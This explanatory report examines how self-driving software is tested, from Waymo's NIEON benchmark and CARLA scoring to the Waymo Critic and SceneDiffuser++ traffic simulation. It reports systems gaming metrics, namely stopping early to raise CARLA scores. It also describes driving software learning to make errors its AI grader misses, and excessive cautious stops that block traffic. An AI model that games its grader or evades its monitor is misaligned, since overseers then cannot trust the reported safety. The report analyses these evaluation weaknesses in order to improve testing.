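Software should not fail a test for hitting something that nobody could have avoided. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into a car's path, emergency braking could not have prevented the collision in 22% of cases from one dataset and 28% from another when the hazard was half a second away.

Waymo deals with this by comparing its software with NIEON, a model of a driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict". Waymo fitted the response times in NIEON, which is older than ReD, to recordings of people who were watching the road when a conflict arose. It then calculates what would happen if this driver only braked, only swerved left or only swerved right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

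NIEON is a demanding standard because everyone sometimes looks away from the road, so no human driver meets it all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening the response time, and it uses a stricter version for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

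Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and road user. In every group, the software must have no more collisions, and no more events with a substantial risk of serious injury, than NIEON, so good results with cars that cut in cannot make up for poor results with pedestrians who cross. The threshold for a substantial risk is 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the standard but do not publish its scores by group.

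The scenarios also need to be the right difficulty, because a conflict that everyone avoids, or that nobody can, does not distinguish good software from bad. Engineers check this by running NIEON with several response times. If the slower and faster versions fail about equally often in a group of scenarios, the engineers add more scenarios to that group.

#### Testing rare conflicts directly

The method's main advantage is that testers do not have to wait for a conflict to arise. Suppose a driver runs a red light into the car's path once per million miles, and the old release collides in 4% of such cases and the new one in 2%. In 1,000 simulated conflicts, the old release would have about 40 collisions and the new one about 20. If the two releases were equally likely to collide, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. On the road, or in simulated traffic with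 the same rate of red-light running, each release would need to drive about a billion miles to meet 1,000 such conflicts. Waymo can run thousands of its scenarios within hours.

Direct tests can also show the limits of the software's ability. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a set of conflict tests in which an automated vehicle collided in six runs and avoided a collision in 210. The six collisions occurred in the runs that required the hardest braking, between 5.6 and 6.1 metres per second squared, while the other 210 required no more than 5.3. The vehicle did not brake at all in any of the six, although the braking required was within the assumed limit of 7.06. A vehicle could make many ordinary trips before it met a conflict hard enough to expose this fault.

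Waymo has evidence that its simulated results are repeatable and do not understate the software's collisions. Engineers ran the full set of scenarios about ten times with the same software release, and a group's collision score rarely changed by more than 1.5% of its scenarios. They also repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins. To pass this check, the simulation had to produce at least as many collisions as the track.

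Coverage is a greater concern. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by safety drivers, all in conflicts that another road user had caused. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing conflicts, but it had found them by driving on public roads.

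Releases can be hard to compare even on a fixed set of conflicts. One new release braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than its predecessor, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions in that group of conflicts, but its slower approach also changed when NIEON began to respond, and NIEON had more collisions too. Relative to NIEON, the new release was worse by one collision. Waymo accepted the change because it considered the new behaviour more cautious.

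### Short routes and the CARLA score

In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many academic researchers use, the choice between short and long routes has depended partly on a scoring formula. On CARLA's public leaderboard, each system drives a set of routes. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

The older rule, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied a system's score by 0.6 for every collision with another vehicle and by 0.7 for every red light it ran. *Bench2Drive* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly these penalties compound. A system that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it breaks no rules, 63 if it runs one red light and 44.1 if it runs two. On routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, the systems of the time scored below 10 out of 100.

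Jia and colleagues responded with 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each route contains one difficult situation, and there are five routes for each of 44 types. Researchers can see which situations a system fails, and a system that gets stuck at the first obstacle is still tested on the others, which it would never have reached on a long route. These advantages do not depend on the scoring formula, but five routes per type are too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

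The low scores on long routes, by contrast, come from the formula. If a system finishes a 10-kilometre route with five vehicle collisions, the older rule gives it 100 × 0.6⁵, or about 8 points. A system with ten collisions gets less than 1 point. The first system crashes half as often, but both score near the bottom of the scale, where a few points' difference is easy to overlook.

| Vehicle collisions on a completed 10 km route | Collisions per km | Older score | Current score |
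|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 60 | 59 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 36 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

A rate per kilometre avoids the problem. It is 0.5 for the first system and 1.0 for the second on a route of any length, and a longer route makes the estimate more precise. CARLA already reports infractions per kilometre alongside the driving score. Readers also need to know how much of each route the system completed, since a system that stops after an easy first kilometre can have a very low rate.

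The older rule even rewarded systems for stopping early. With one collision every 2 kilometres, a system that finished the 10-kilometre route would score 8, but one that stopped after 4 kilometres would score 40 × 0.6², or 14. CARLA found that participants had learned to do this, and it changed the rule in March 2025. The current formula, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, divides the completed percentage by one plus the sum of the penalties, which include 0.7 for each vehicle collision. The same system would now score 17 if it stopped after 4 kilometres and 22 if it finished.

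The current score still depends on route length. A system that collides once every 2 kilometres would score 59 on a 2-kilometre route and 22 on a 10-kilometre one, although it drives equally well on both. Other benchmarks still multiply penalties, including Bench2Drive, as Wang and colleagues describe it, and Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres according to *BLUE* (2026). Scores from routes of different lengths, or from before and after the rule change, are therefore not comparable.

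Short routes have also shaped what researchers count as a long drive. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) uses one benchmark in which any route over 500 metres is "long", and another whose routes are so easy to finish that it does not report completion separately. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a score of 87 for its system on Bench2Drive, but states that the benchmark's short routes do not reflect the long-term planning that CARLA's longer routes require.

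Scores on short routes can be misleading too. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a system spent standing still, so the systems that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable. As with the long routes, the remedy is a better score, which researchers can calculate from existing results without rerunning the simulations.

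### What a perfect short test would miss

Even with perfect images, realistic agents and a complete list of conflicts, a short test would start the car in a situation that the software's own driving did not create. In pseudo-simulation, the starting positions depend on where a human driver went. In Waymo's tests, engineers choose the conflict the car will face. On a full trip, the software's earlier decisions determine the car's lane, speed and distance from the car ahead. If a new release follows other cars more closely than before, it will have less room when one brakes suddenly, but a test that starts every release with the same gap will not show this.

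Short tests also don't measure exposure, or how often a vehicle gets into conflicts. Kusano and colleagues do not weight their scenarios by frequency, and they state that the tests are not meant to estimate a crash rate. A release that causes twice as many conflicts as the previous one could therefore get the same results.

Some of what passengers and cities care about, such as journey time and the share of trips that end at the right place without help, depends on the whole trip rather than any single event. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of missing each turn because it changes lanes too late. Tests of single turns would show a 99% success rate, but on a trip with 20 turns, the car would have an 18% chance of missing at least one. That calculation assumes the turns are independent, but a missed turn sends the car down streets it had not planned to use, perhaps with heavier traffic and harder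 turns. A developer has to simulate the rest of the trip to find out what happens there.

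## Waymo's SimulationCity and the statistics of a trip

Waymo announced SimulationCity, a simulator for whole trips, in 2021. Its engineers had used short simulations of single events to refine isolated skills, such as getting past a double-parked car. According to Waymo's announcement post, *Simulation City*, the company also wanted to know whether those skills worked together well enough to complete a trip safely and efficiently.

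SimulationCity generates entire journeys. Waymo's examples were a 20-minute passenger ride across San Francisco, an 8-hour truck run from Tucson to Austin, and an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas. Waymo drew on more than 20 million miles of its own autonomous driving, NHTSA's crash data, and studies that record how ordinary people drive. The simulator also produces sensor data, including the effects of raindrops on the sensors and glare from a low sun. For trucks, it varies the load in the trailer.

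The simulator picks the behaviour of other road users at random from distributions meant to match the real world. Waymo gives the example of a driver who follows too closely at an intersection. Most such drivers brake in time, but a few are distracted and do not. A single simulated encounter would probably end harmlessly, so Waymo runs many variations to find out how often each outcome occurs.

Waymo wrote that simulated outcomes converge with those on the road as the number of variations grows. It gave no figures and did not say which outcomes it had compared. Running more variations cannot by itself make the simulation match the road. If 2% of real tailgaters brake too late but only 1% of simulated ones do, simulating a million encounters will estimate the 1% more precisely without bringing it closer to 2%.

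Waymo's later publications on simulation cover methods more than accuracy. In 2025, Tan and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, listed possible uses for a whole-trip simulator, including estimating safety and quality rates before a release. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a newer simulator that generates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars may never have encountered. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo acknowledged that longer simulations take more computation and are harder to keep stable, and it described a more efficient version for longer scenes. It did not report how long those scenes last or compare any trip statistic with real driving.

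### What developers can measure over a trip

Suppose a new release waits three seconds longer than the old one before it enters each junction. In a ten-second test, the car crosses a little late without hitting anyone or breaking a rule, so it passes. But on a 20-minute trip with 20 such junctions, travel time increases by a minute, or 5%. A robotaxi that spent its whole day on trips like this would complete about 5% fewer of them.

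An engineer could also estimate this delay by timing the car in each short test and multiplying the average delay by the number of junctions. Traffic lights make this estimate less reliable. For example, suppose the car loses three seconds before reaching a light that is green for 45 seconds and red for 45. If it arrives at a random moment, there is a 47% chance that it would have waited there for at least three seconds anyway, so the delay doesn't change when it leaves the light. There is also a 1-in-30 chance that the delay makes it miss the green and lose at least 45 seconds. Over many arrivals, the average loss is still three seconds.

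On some streets, however, the city times the lights so that steady traffic meets one green after another. Cars there don't reach the lights at random times, and a slightly slower car could fall behind the sequence and stop at several reds. A developer has to simulate the whole street with its real light timings to find out how much time the car loses.

The completion rate is the share of trips in which the car takes the rider to the requested destination without anyone having to retrieve the car. The car normally can't reach the destination in a ten-second test, so a pass means only that it was driving properly when the test ended.

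Stops are harder to define. Favarò and colleagues call it a stop if the car can recover and a stranding if someone has to retrieve it. In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services, defined a "stoppage event" as a stop that the car cannot end without help from a remote assistant or someone on the street. Waiting at a red light or for a passenger does not count. Companies must include stoppages of at least 30 seconds in monthly totals and report details of each one that lasts two minutes or more.

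A ten-second test is too short to contain a reportable stoppage. It can show that the car stopped, but not whether it would have started moving again by itself five seconds later. The CPUC also counts from the moment the car stops, even if it first stopped for a routine reason. If a car waits 60 seconds at a red light and then stays there for another 65 because it needs help, the stoppage lasts 125 seconds. A test that began when the light turned green would record only the last 65 seconds.

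Developers also need a rule that separates improper stops from justified ones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) counts a stall when the car stops after making less than half the progress a human driver made in the same event. A stop does not count if the human also stopped, another road user blocks the way, or the car is waiting just before a stop line. The rule agreed with manual inspection in 47 of 48 events. Engineers could not apply it unchanged to a generated trip, because no human has driven that trip.

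Pick-up and drop-off quality depends on where the car stops and how far the rider has to walk. Waymo simulates the rider's walk to the car and estimates whether the pick-up would earn a good rating, based partly on feedback from past riders. The result depends heavily on the car's earlier decisions, such as whether to take a free space half a block away or drive on and risk having to circle. A test that starts ten seconds before the car stops leaves out that choice.

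Travel time can be misleading if developers ignore the rider's walk. A car that lets its rider out 80 metres early saves about ten seconds of driving at 30 km/h, but the rider then has to walk for about a minute.

A trip's energy use includes detours and the power the computers and air conditioning draw while the car waits. Short tests can misstate it because they often begin or end with the car at speed. A two-tonne car travelling at 15 metres per second has about 0.06 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy. In a test that covers only the acceleration, all of this energy appears as consumption, although an electric car would recover some of it when it braked.

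Comfort is easier to measure in short tests, which can record how sharply a car brakes or turns. But a passenger who does not mind one firm stop may feel sick after thirty of them in one trip.

### Requests for remote help

Waymo's cars can request guidance from a remote assistant. A developer can count the requests per trip, but the wait for an answer also depends on how many other cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco overloaded the remote assistance system, even though the cars handled most of the individual intersections correctly.

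Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation before the car proceeds. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes a Waymo statement that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in January that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

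Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people retrieved the car. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

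A simple queue shows how the delays could grow so quickly. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly, but if 24 arrive, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant.

Neither a test of one car at one dark signal nor a simulation of one car's whole trip would reveal this problem. But the trip simulation can estimate how many requests each car would make in a blackout, and engineers can use that estimate in a simulation of the whole fleet and its assistants. Waymo said in 2021 that it could simulate any number of vehicles, but it did not say whether they would share streets or remote assistants.

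Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces requests. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, emergency plans also need to cover a loss of communications, when no request would get through.

Outsiders have little data to check a simulated rate of requests against. After investigating the companies' remote operations, US senator Edward Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators".

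### Impeded progress as a safety criterion

Waymo also treats improper stops as a safety problem. Its sixth release criterion, impeded progress, compares the predicted rates of improper stops, strandings and slowings with target rates. Favarò and colleagues list four parts:

- events near roads that allow fast travel;
- delays to other vehicles;
- trips that the car cannot complete, and cases in which it cannot accept new trips and someone has to recover it away from a depot;
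- the estimated contribution of these events to the collision rate.

The first part matters because a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard. A driver who approaches at 30 metres per second (67 mph), reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 15 metres per second (35 mph) unless there is room to swerve.

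Favarò and colleagues suggest measuring the duration of these events relative to exposure, for example as minutes stopped per thousand miles. This can rank releases differently from a simple count. Over the same distance, one release might make ten improper stops of 20 seconds each, and another might make two of 300 seconds each. The second release makes fewer stops but blocks the road for 600 seconds instead of 200.

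The targets also depend on the size of the planned deployment. At one stranding per 10,000 trips, a service with 500 trips a day would have one every 20 days, while a service with 30,000 trips a day would have three a day. Waymo said in January 2026 that its California service provided tens of thousands of trips a day. Favarò and colleagues do not say how much of the prediction comes from simulated trips.

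A separate criterion for impeded progress also makes it harder to improve the collision rate by making the driving worse in other ways. For example, a developer could avoid many collisions by having the car stop whenever its software is uncertain. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which cautious stops caused trouble, including one in which cars obstructed traffic after stopping because of bad weather.

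Clearing a stopped car can also take first responders away from more urgent work. At a hearing on the San Francisco blackout, city officials and Waymo agreed that first responders had to move disabled vehicles too often, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

### Emergency scenes and closed roads

Tan and colleagues give encounters with emergency vehicles as an example of events that last longer than most simulations. US regulators have since made such encounters a priority. In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Local media had reported that a Waymo car in Dallas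 partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. In the letter, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

Suppose a fire engine approaches a driverless car from behind. The car has to detect it and pull over, which a ten-second test can check. The engine then stops 50 metres ahead, and the crew lays hoses across the road. The car has to keep clear of the firefighters, turn around without driving over a hose and find another route. It may have pulled over in a place that let the engine pass but left the car no room to turn.

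A trip-level simulation can cover the whole sequence, but the result is credible only if the simulated fire crew parks, walks around and directs traffic as a real one would. A traffic model trained mainly on ordinary driving may simulate this behavior badly.

A closed road can cause a failure that no single short test would reveal. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that can recognise a burning vehicle ahead as a reason to turn around or take another route, even when the lane is physically clear. A short test can check that decision. But if the route planner does not store the closure, it may keep directing the car around the block and back to the same place, so the car would never arrive even though each turn would pass its own test.

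### How the Waymo Critic grades trips

People cannot review all of Waymo's simulated driving. At an average of 20 mph, ten billion simulated miles amount to 500 million hours, so the company relies on the Critic, the AI system that also reviews its real driving. Engineers can divide the number of problems the Critic flags by the miles or trips driven to get a rate for each release.

Waymo wrote in August 2026 that, without a good Critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because, as Waymo explained in 2025, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The company adapts this model to each task, then trains smaller, faster models to reproduce the results. The Critic also helps to train the driving software, which receives rewards and penalties for its actions in simulation.

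A gap in the original model could therefore affect all three systems. If the model had learned little about firefighters' hand signals, for example, the car might drive past a firefighter signalling it to stop. The simulated firefighter might step aside as if nothing had happened, and the Critic might not flag the event.

Suppose the driving software makes 1,000 errors and the Critic misses 5% of them, so 50 go unnoticed. If 100 of those 1,000 errors come from a gap that the Critic shares, and it misses 90% of them and 5% of the rest, then 135 errors go unnoticed, two thirds of them from the shared gap.

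Training could make this worse. As the driving software learns to avoid what the Critic penalises, a larger share of its remaining errors will be ones the Critic does not detect. A fall in flagged errors would then overstate the improvement.

The Critic has some advantages over the driving software it evaluates. It analyses recordings, so it can use what happened afterwards, such as whether a pedestrian stepped into the road. Waymo also trains it for a different task, so it won't necessarily repeat all of the driving software's mistakes.

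To find errors the Critic misses, engineers would have to review a random sample of the trips it does not flag. If they checked 3,000 of these trips thoroughly and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged trips contained one. Waymo does not state in its two posts how often the Critic misses an error. Collisions and strandings on the road provide a separate check, since the company would normally learn of them without the Critic.

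### Cities where the fleet has never driven

Waymo also presented SimulationCity in 2021 as a way to prepare for new cities. Waymo wrote that it could upload a map of a city where its cars had never driven autonomously, place a car on it, and use its existing miles and other data to infer how local road users might behave.

A detailed map gives the simulator the locations of lanes, crossings and traffic lights, but no information about how closely people follow each other, how often they run red lights or how readily they let another car in. Waymo's method therefore assumes that drivers in the new city behave much like drivers on similar roads elsewhere. This is probably a reasonable starting point, but Waymo (2023) said it sent its cars on road trips to other regions because driving culture and conditions differ.

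Even a modest difference between cities can distort a trip statistic. Suppose a car turning left across traffic waits an average of 20 seconds for a usable gap in the cities Waymo knows, but 40 seconds in a new one. If a trip includes five such turns, a simulation based on the familiar cities would underestimate its duration by 100 seconds, or about 8% of a 20-minute trip. The simulation would also miss any additional requests for remote help that the longer waits might cause.

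The newer Waymo World Model can turn ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data. This helps engineers test how the software handles unfamiliar surroundings, such as a snowy road in Norway. But a few videos would not show how often local drivers run red lights, which a developer needs to know to predict a collision rate.

Waymo combines simulation with local driving. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares its cars' performance in each new city with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software if necessary. Waymo says that it finds fewer such peculiarities with each new city, which suggests that much of what its software has learned transfers. Waymo does not say how many it found or whether simulation had predicted them. It also wrote in 2025 that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replicate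 the range of situations its cars meet when they drive alone.

Local preparation can still take many months. In July 2026, Waymo planned to start driverless rides in Denver within weeks, ten months after launching in the city (Metzger, *No-mo drivers*, 2026). Permits and winter weather may account for some of that time, so the ten months do not measure how much the company still had to learn on Denver's streets.

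## Generating the traffic for a whole trip: SceneDiffuser++ and its successors

A log can supply the other road users for a ten-second test, but not for a whole trip. The public recordings that Waymo's researchers use are 9.1 seconds long. A car at 20 mph covers about 80 metres in that time, and more than 10 kilometres in a 20-minute trip. Simulation drift makes even the recorded traffic unrealistic once the ego vehicle departs from its logged speed, so nearly all the traffic on a simulated trip has to come from a source other than the log.

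Tan and colleagues use the name CitySim for a simulator that takes a city map, a start and end point and a piece of driving software, and generates the whole trip between the two points. It has to add and remove road users, move them realistically, operate the traffic lights, and work out which road users the planner can see. A pedestrian behind a bus, for example, must stay hidden until stepping out.

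Older simulators handled this with rules. MetaDrive, an open-source simulator, puts vehicles at random starting points and recycles any that get too far from the ego vehicle. *LimSim* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) takes a more elaborate approach, starting from travel demand and giving every vehicle a route through a city's road network. Vehicles near the ego vehicle plan their movements in detail and take each other into account, while the rest follow simple formulas. Such a simulation can run for as long as the user likes. Wen and colleagues pointed out that simulators that learned from recordings could not do this, because the recordings were short and covered small areas.

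However, rule-based drivers tend to behave too much alike. With SceneDiffuser++, presented in June 2025, Tan and colleagues tried to generate long simulations using a model that learns traffic behavior from recordings.

### A scene as a table of numbers

SceneDiffuser++ represents traffic as a table with three dimensions: agents, moments in time and features. It holds up to 128 agents at ten moments per second. The features are an agent's position, heading, size and type, plus a number called validity that records whether the agent is present. A second table holds the position, colour and validity of each traffic light. For one 9.1-second clip, the agent table contains more than 100,000 numbers.

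The model fills in the unknown parts of these tables by diffusion, a method that many image generators also use. In training, the researchers add random noise to tables from real drives, and a neural network learns to remove it. If *x* is the real table and *ε* is noise, the noisy table at level *t* is

*z*ₜ = cos(π*t*/2) × *x* + sin(π*t*/2) × *ε*

At *t* = 0 this is the real table, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. To generate new traffic, the model starts from pure noise and works back in 32 steps. At each step, the network estimates the clean table, and the model then adds back a little less noise than before. Entries for moments that have already happened stay at their known values, so the generated future has to fit the past. Different starting noise gives different futures for the same past.

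SceneDiffuser++ uses a learned validity value in place of the rules that older simulators used to add and remove vehicles. Tan and colleagues set an agent's validity to 1 when the recording vehicle's sensors detected it and to 0 when they didn't. The value therefore changes to 1 when a car comes into view, and to 0 when the car leaves or something hides it. The network learns these events together, from how often and where they occur in real drives.

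The model therefore does not distinguish a hidden agent from an absent one. A cyclist who rides behind a parked truck has no position while out of sight. The cyclist can reappear on the other side because the model's input still includes the last few moments, but an agent hidden for longer drops out of the input, and the model can give its row in the table to a new agent. The difference often does not matter for the planner, which cannot see behind the truck either. But whether someone steps out from behind a bus depends on a new random draw, not on whether a simulated person has been walking there.

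Absent agents also cause a problem in training, because a car that does not exist has no position for the network to learn. Tan and colleagues considered two simple solutions. Training on zeros in place of the missing values was unstable, because an agent's coordinates then jump abruptly whenever it appears or disappears. Ignoring the missing values let meaningless numbers build up in those cells during generation.

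SceneDiffuser++ gives each agent a validity value that marks whether it is present. It sets an absent agent's other features to zero, but in training it penalises the network only for errors in that agent's validity. During generation it uses "soft clipping", which multiplies each agent's other features by its estimated validity after every step. For example, a car 40 metres ahead enters the next step 36 metres ahead if its validity is 0.9, or 4 metres ahead if it is 0.1. As the noise disappears, the validity settles near 0 or 1, so the car either gets its full position or is treated as absent. Rounding the validity to 0 or 1 at every step instead made the number of agents much less realistic. With no clipping, the number was realistic, but more agents collided or left the road.

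### From nine seconds to several minutes

The training clips are much shorter than a trip, but they contain cars that enter, leave, become hidden from view and stop at lights. To simulate a longer drive, the model generates a few seconds of traffic, treats them as the past and continues from there. It can repeat this indefinitely.

The maps in the original dataset cover only the area the recording vehicle could have reached within the clip. Tan and colleagues therefore obtained larger maps that extend 1 kilometre around the recorded path. Even these are small for a trip, since a car driving straight ahead at 8 metres per second (18 mph) would reach the edge in about two minutes.

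The ego vehicle needs a planner separate from the world model, the learned model that generates everything around the vehicle. An earlier version, SceneDiffuser, generated the movements of the ego vehicle and all other agents together. This allows collusion, in which the traffic accommodates a manoeuvre before the ego vehicle makes it. For example, a crossing car might start to slow before the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it, which would make a dangerous decision look harmless.

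SceneDiffuser++ gives the planner only what the world model has already generated, and the world model only the ego vehicle's past actions. In some experiments, Tan and colleagues used SceneDiffuser++ as both planner and world model, with separate random draws so that the two copies could not share a plan.

The two copies still drive similarly because they learned from the same recordings. In Zhang and colleagues' short scenes, the traffic hit the ego vehicle far less often when the same model controlled both. Developers testing their own software do not have this advantage, so results from a model that drives among copies of itself may be too favourable.

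None of the planners in these experiments had a set trip to complete. SceneDiffuser++ drives without a destination, and the rule-based planner heads for a random one. Tan and colleagues say they were studying the traffic and assumed a developer's planner would follow its own route. They therefore did not measure travel time, progress or arrivals, although they list measuring travel time as one use of whole-trip simulation.

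### Grading a minute of traffic

A simulated minute of traffic has no matching recording to compare it with, because the ego vehicle soon reaches streets and encounters that are not in the log. Tan and colleagues instead divided each 60-second simulation into windows as long as the recorded clips and measured statistics such as how many agents appeared in each one. For each window, they compared a histogram of the results from all the simulated scenes with a histogram from the logs.

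The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two histograms differ. If *p*ᵢ is the share of logged scenes in bar *i* and *q*ᵢ the share of simulated ones, the divergence is

½ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2

The divergence is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If half of the real windows contained more than 30 agents but only a tenth of the simulated ones did, it would be 0.15. The measure is symmetric, so swapping the two shares would give the same value.

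One set of tests used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula that nuPlan also uses, to control the ego vehicle. Three different models supplied the traffic. The planner and the traffic model each planned four seconds at a time.

| Divergence from the logs (lower is better) | IDM traffic | SceneDiffuser | SceneDiffuser++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
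| Agents entering | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Agents leaving | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Distance at which agents enter | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Distance at which agents leave | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Share of agents off the road | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Share of agents in a collision | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Average speed | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Average of all eight | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

SceneDiffuser++ has a much better average, but the first five measures depend directly on agents entering and leaving, which the other two models cannot simulate. On the last three measures, the averages are 0.46 for IDM traffic, 0.43 for SceneDiffuser and 0.42 for SceneDiffuser++. The experiment therefore shows that a long simulation needs a way to add and remove agents, but it gives little evidence that agents in SceneDiffuser++ drive more realistically than those in the other two models.

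Without this ability, SceneDiffuser had to keep all its original agents within range of the ego vehicle, and over a minute of simulation the traffic came to a standstill near the starting point.

The score also depends on which planner drives the ego vehicle. For average speed, the divergence of SceneDiffuser++ traffic was 0.59 with the IDM planner, 0.39 with SceneDiffuser and 0.31 with SceneDiffuser++ itself. An unusual planner changes the traffic around it, so the traffic model is not necessarily the cause of a poor score.

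### Why the collisions got worse

With the IDM planner, SceneDiffuser++ did worse than both older models only on collisions, the measure that matters most for a safety test. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the way the model adds agents. In each four-second block, it places new cars without information about where the planner will take the ego vehicle. At 15 metres per second, the ego vehicle travels 60 metres in that time, and a new car may appear in its path. The older models add no agents, and their existing agents continue along paths that were safe to begin with.

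The older models may therefore have done better partly because they had less traffic to hit. The measure counts collisions between any two agents, so it is not the ego vehicle's collision rate.

Between exchanges, the planner and the world model can steer their vehicles into each other because neither has the other's latest movements. Exchanging movements more often shortens that time. Tan and colleagues tested this with SceneDiffuser++ as both planner and world model, again in 60-second simulations.

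| Divergence from the logs, by time between exchanges | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents in a collision | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Average speed | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Number of agents | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Agents entering | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

With frequent exchanges, collisions became more realistic, but the number of agents became less realistic. The model generates several seconds at a time and spreads new arrivals over them, so if it keeps only the first second before starting again, it loses the cars that would have arrived later.

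This trade-off is awkward for developers. Real driving software updates its plan many times a second, so a realistic test needs frequent exchanges. But an error in the number of cars on the street changes the ego vehicle's exposure.

### From one minute to five

Tan and colleagues also varied the length of the simulation, with SceneDiffuser++ in both roles and four seconds between exchanges.

| Divergence from the logs, by length of simulation | 30 s | 60 s | 2 min | 5 min |
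|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Agents entering | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Share of agents off the road | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Share of agents breaking traffic-light rules | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Distance at which agents enter | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Share of agents in a collision | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The overall score, which in this experiment includes the traffic-light measures, worsened from 0.19 at 30 seconds to 0.25 at five minutes, a modest decline for a model trained on clips no longer than 9.1 seconds. New agents continued to appear at realistic distances, but their number drifted away from the logs as small errors accumulated. Each figure is an average over the whole simulation, so the final minute is probably worse than the five-minute figure.

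A 20-minute trip is four times as long as the longest of these simulations. The divergence for the number of agents grew by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 each time the length doubled. If that continued, the divergence would reach about 0.49 at 20 minutes, but nobody has reported measuring it.

The grading method is also limited because each window lasts only about nine seconds. It can detect a street with too many cars, but cannot directly check whether a queue takes too long to clear or whether the same driver waits at one red light after another. The scores therefore do not cover effects that build up over minutes, which are a main reason for simulating whole trips.

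SceneDiffuser++ closely reproduces the order in which traffic lights change, with a divergence of 0.04 for the 60-second simulations. Tan and colleagues left out every moment at which a light stayed the same, so the score measures whether red follows yellow but not how long the red lasts.

The model probably simulates the duration of red lights poorly, because a red light can easily outlast a 9.1-second clip. A few seconds of past traffic don't show whether a light has been red for 10 seconds or 40, although the length of the queue may give a hint. In the worst case, a simulated light would be equally likely to change at every moment, however long it had been red. If red lasted 45 seconds on average, a car that arrived during the red would then wait an average of 45 seconds, compared with 22.5 seconds at a real light with a fixed 45-second red. The model also has no information about the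 timing plan that coordinates the lights along a street. A developer who wanted to predict travel times would do better to take the signal timings from the city.

### InfGen and the empty street

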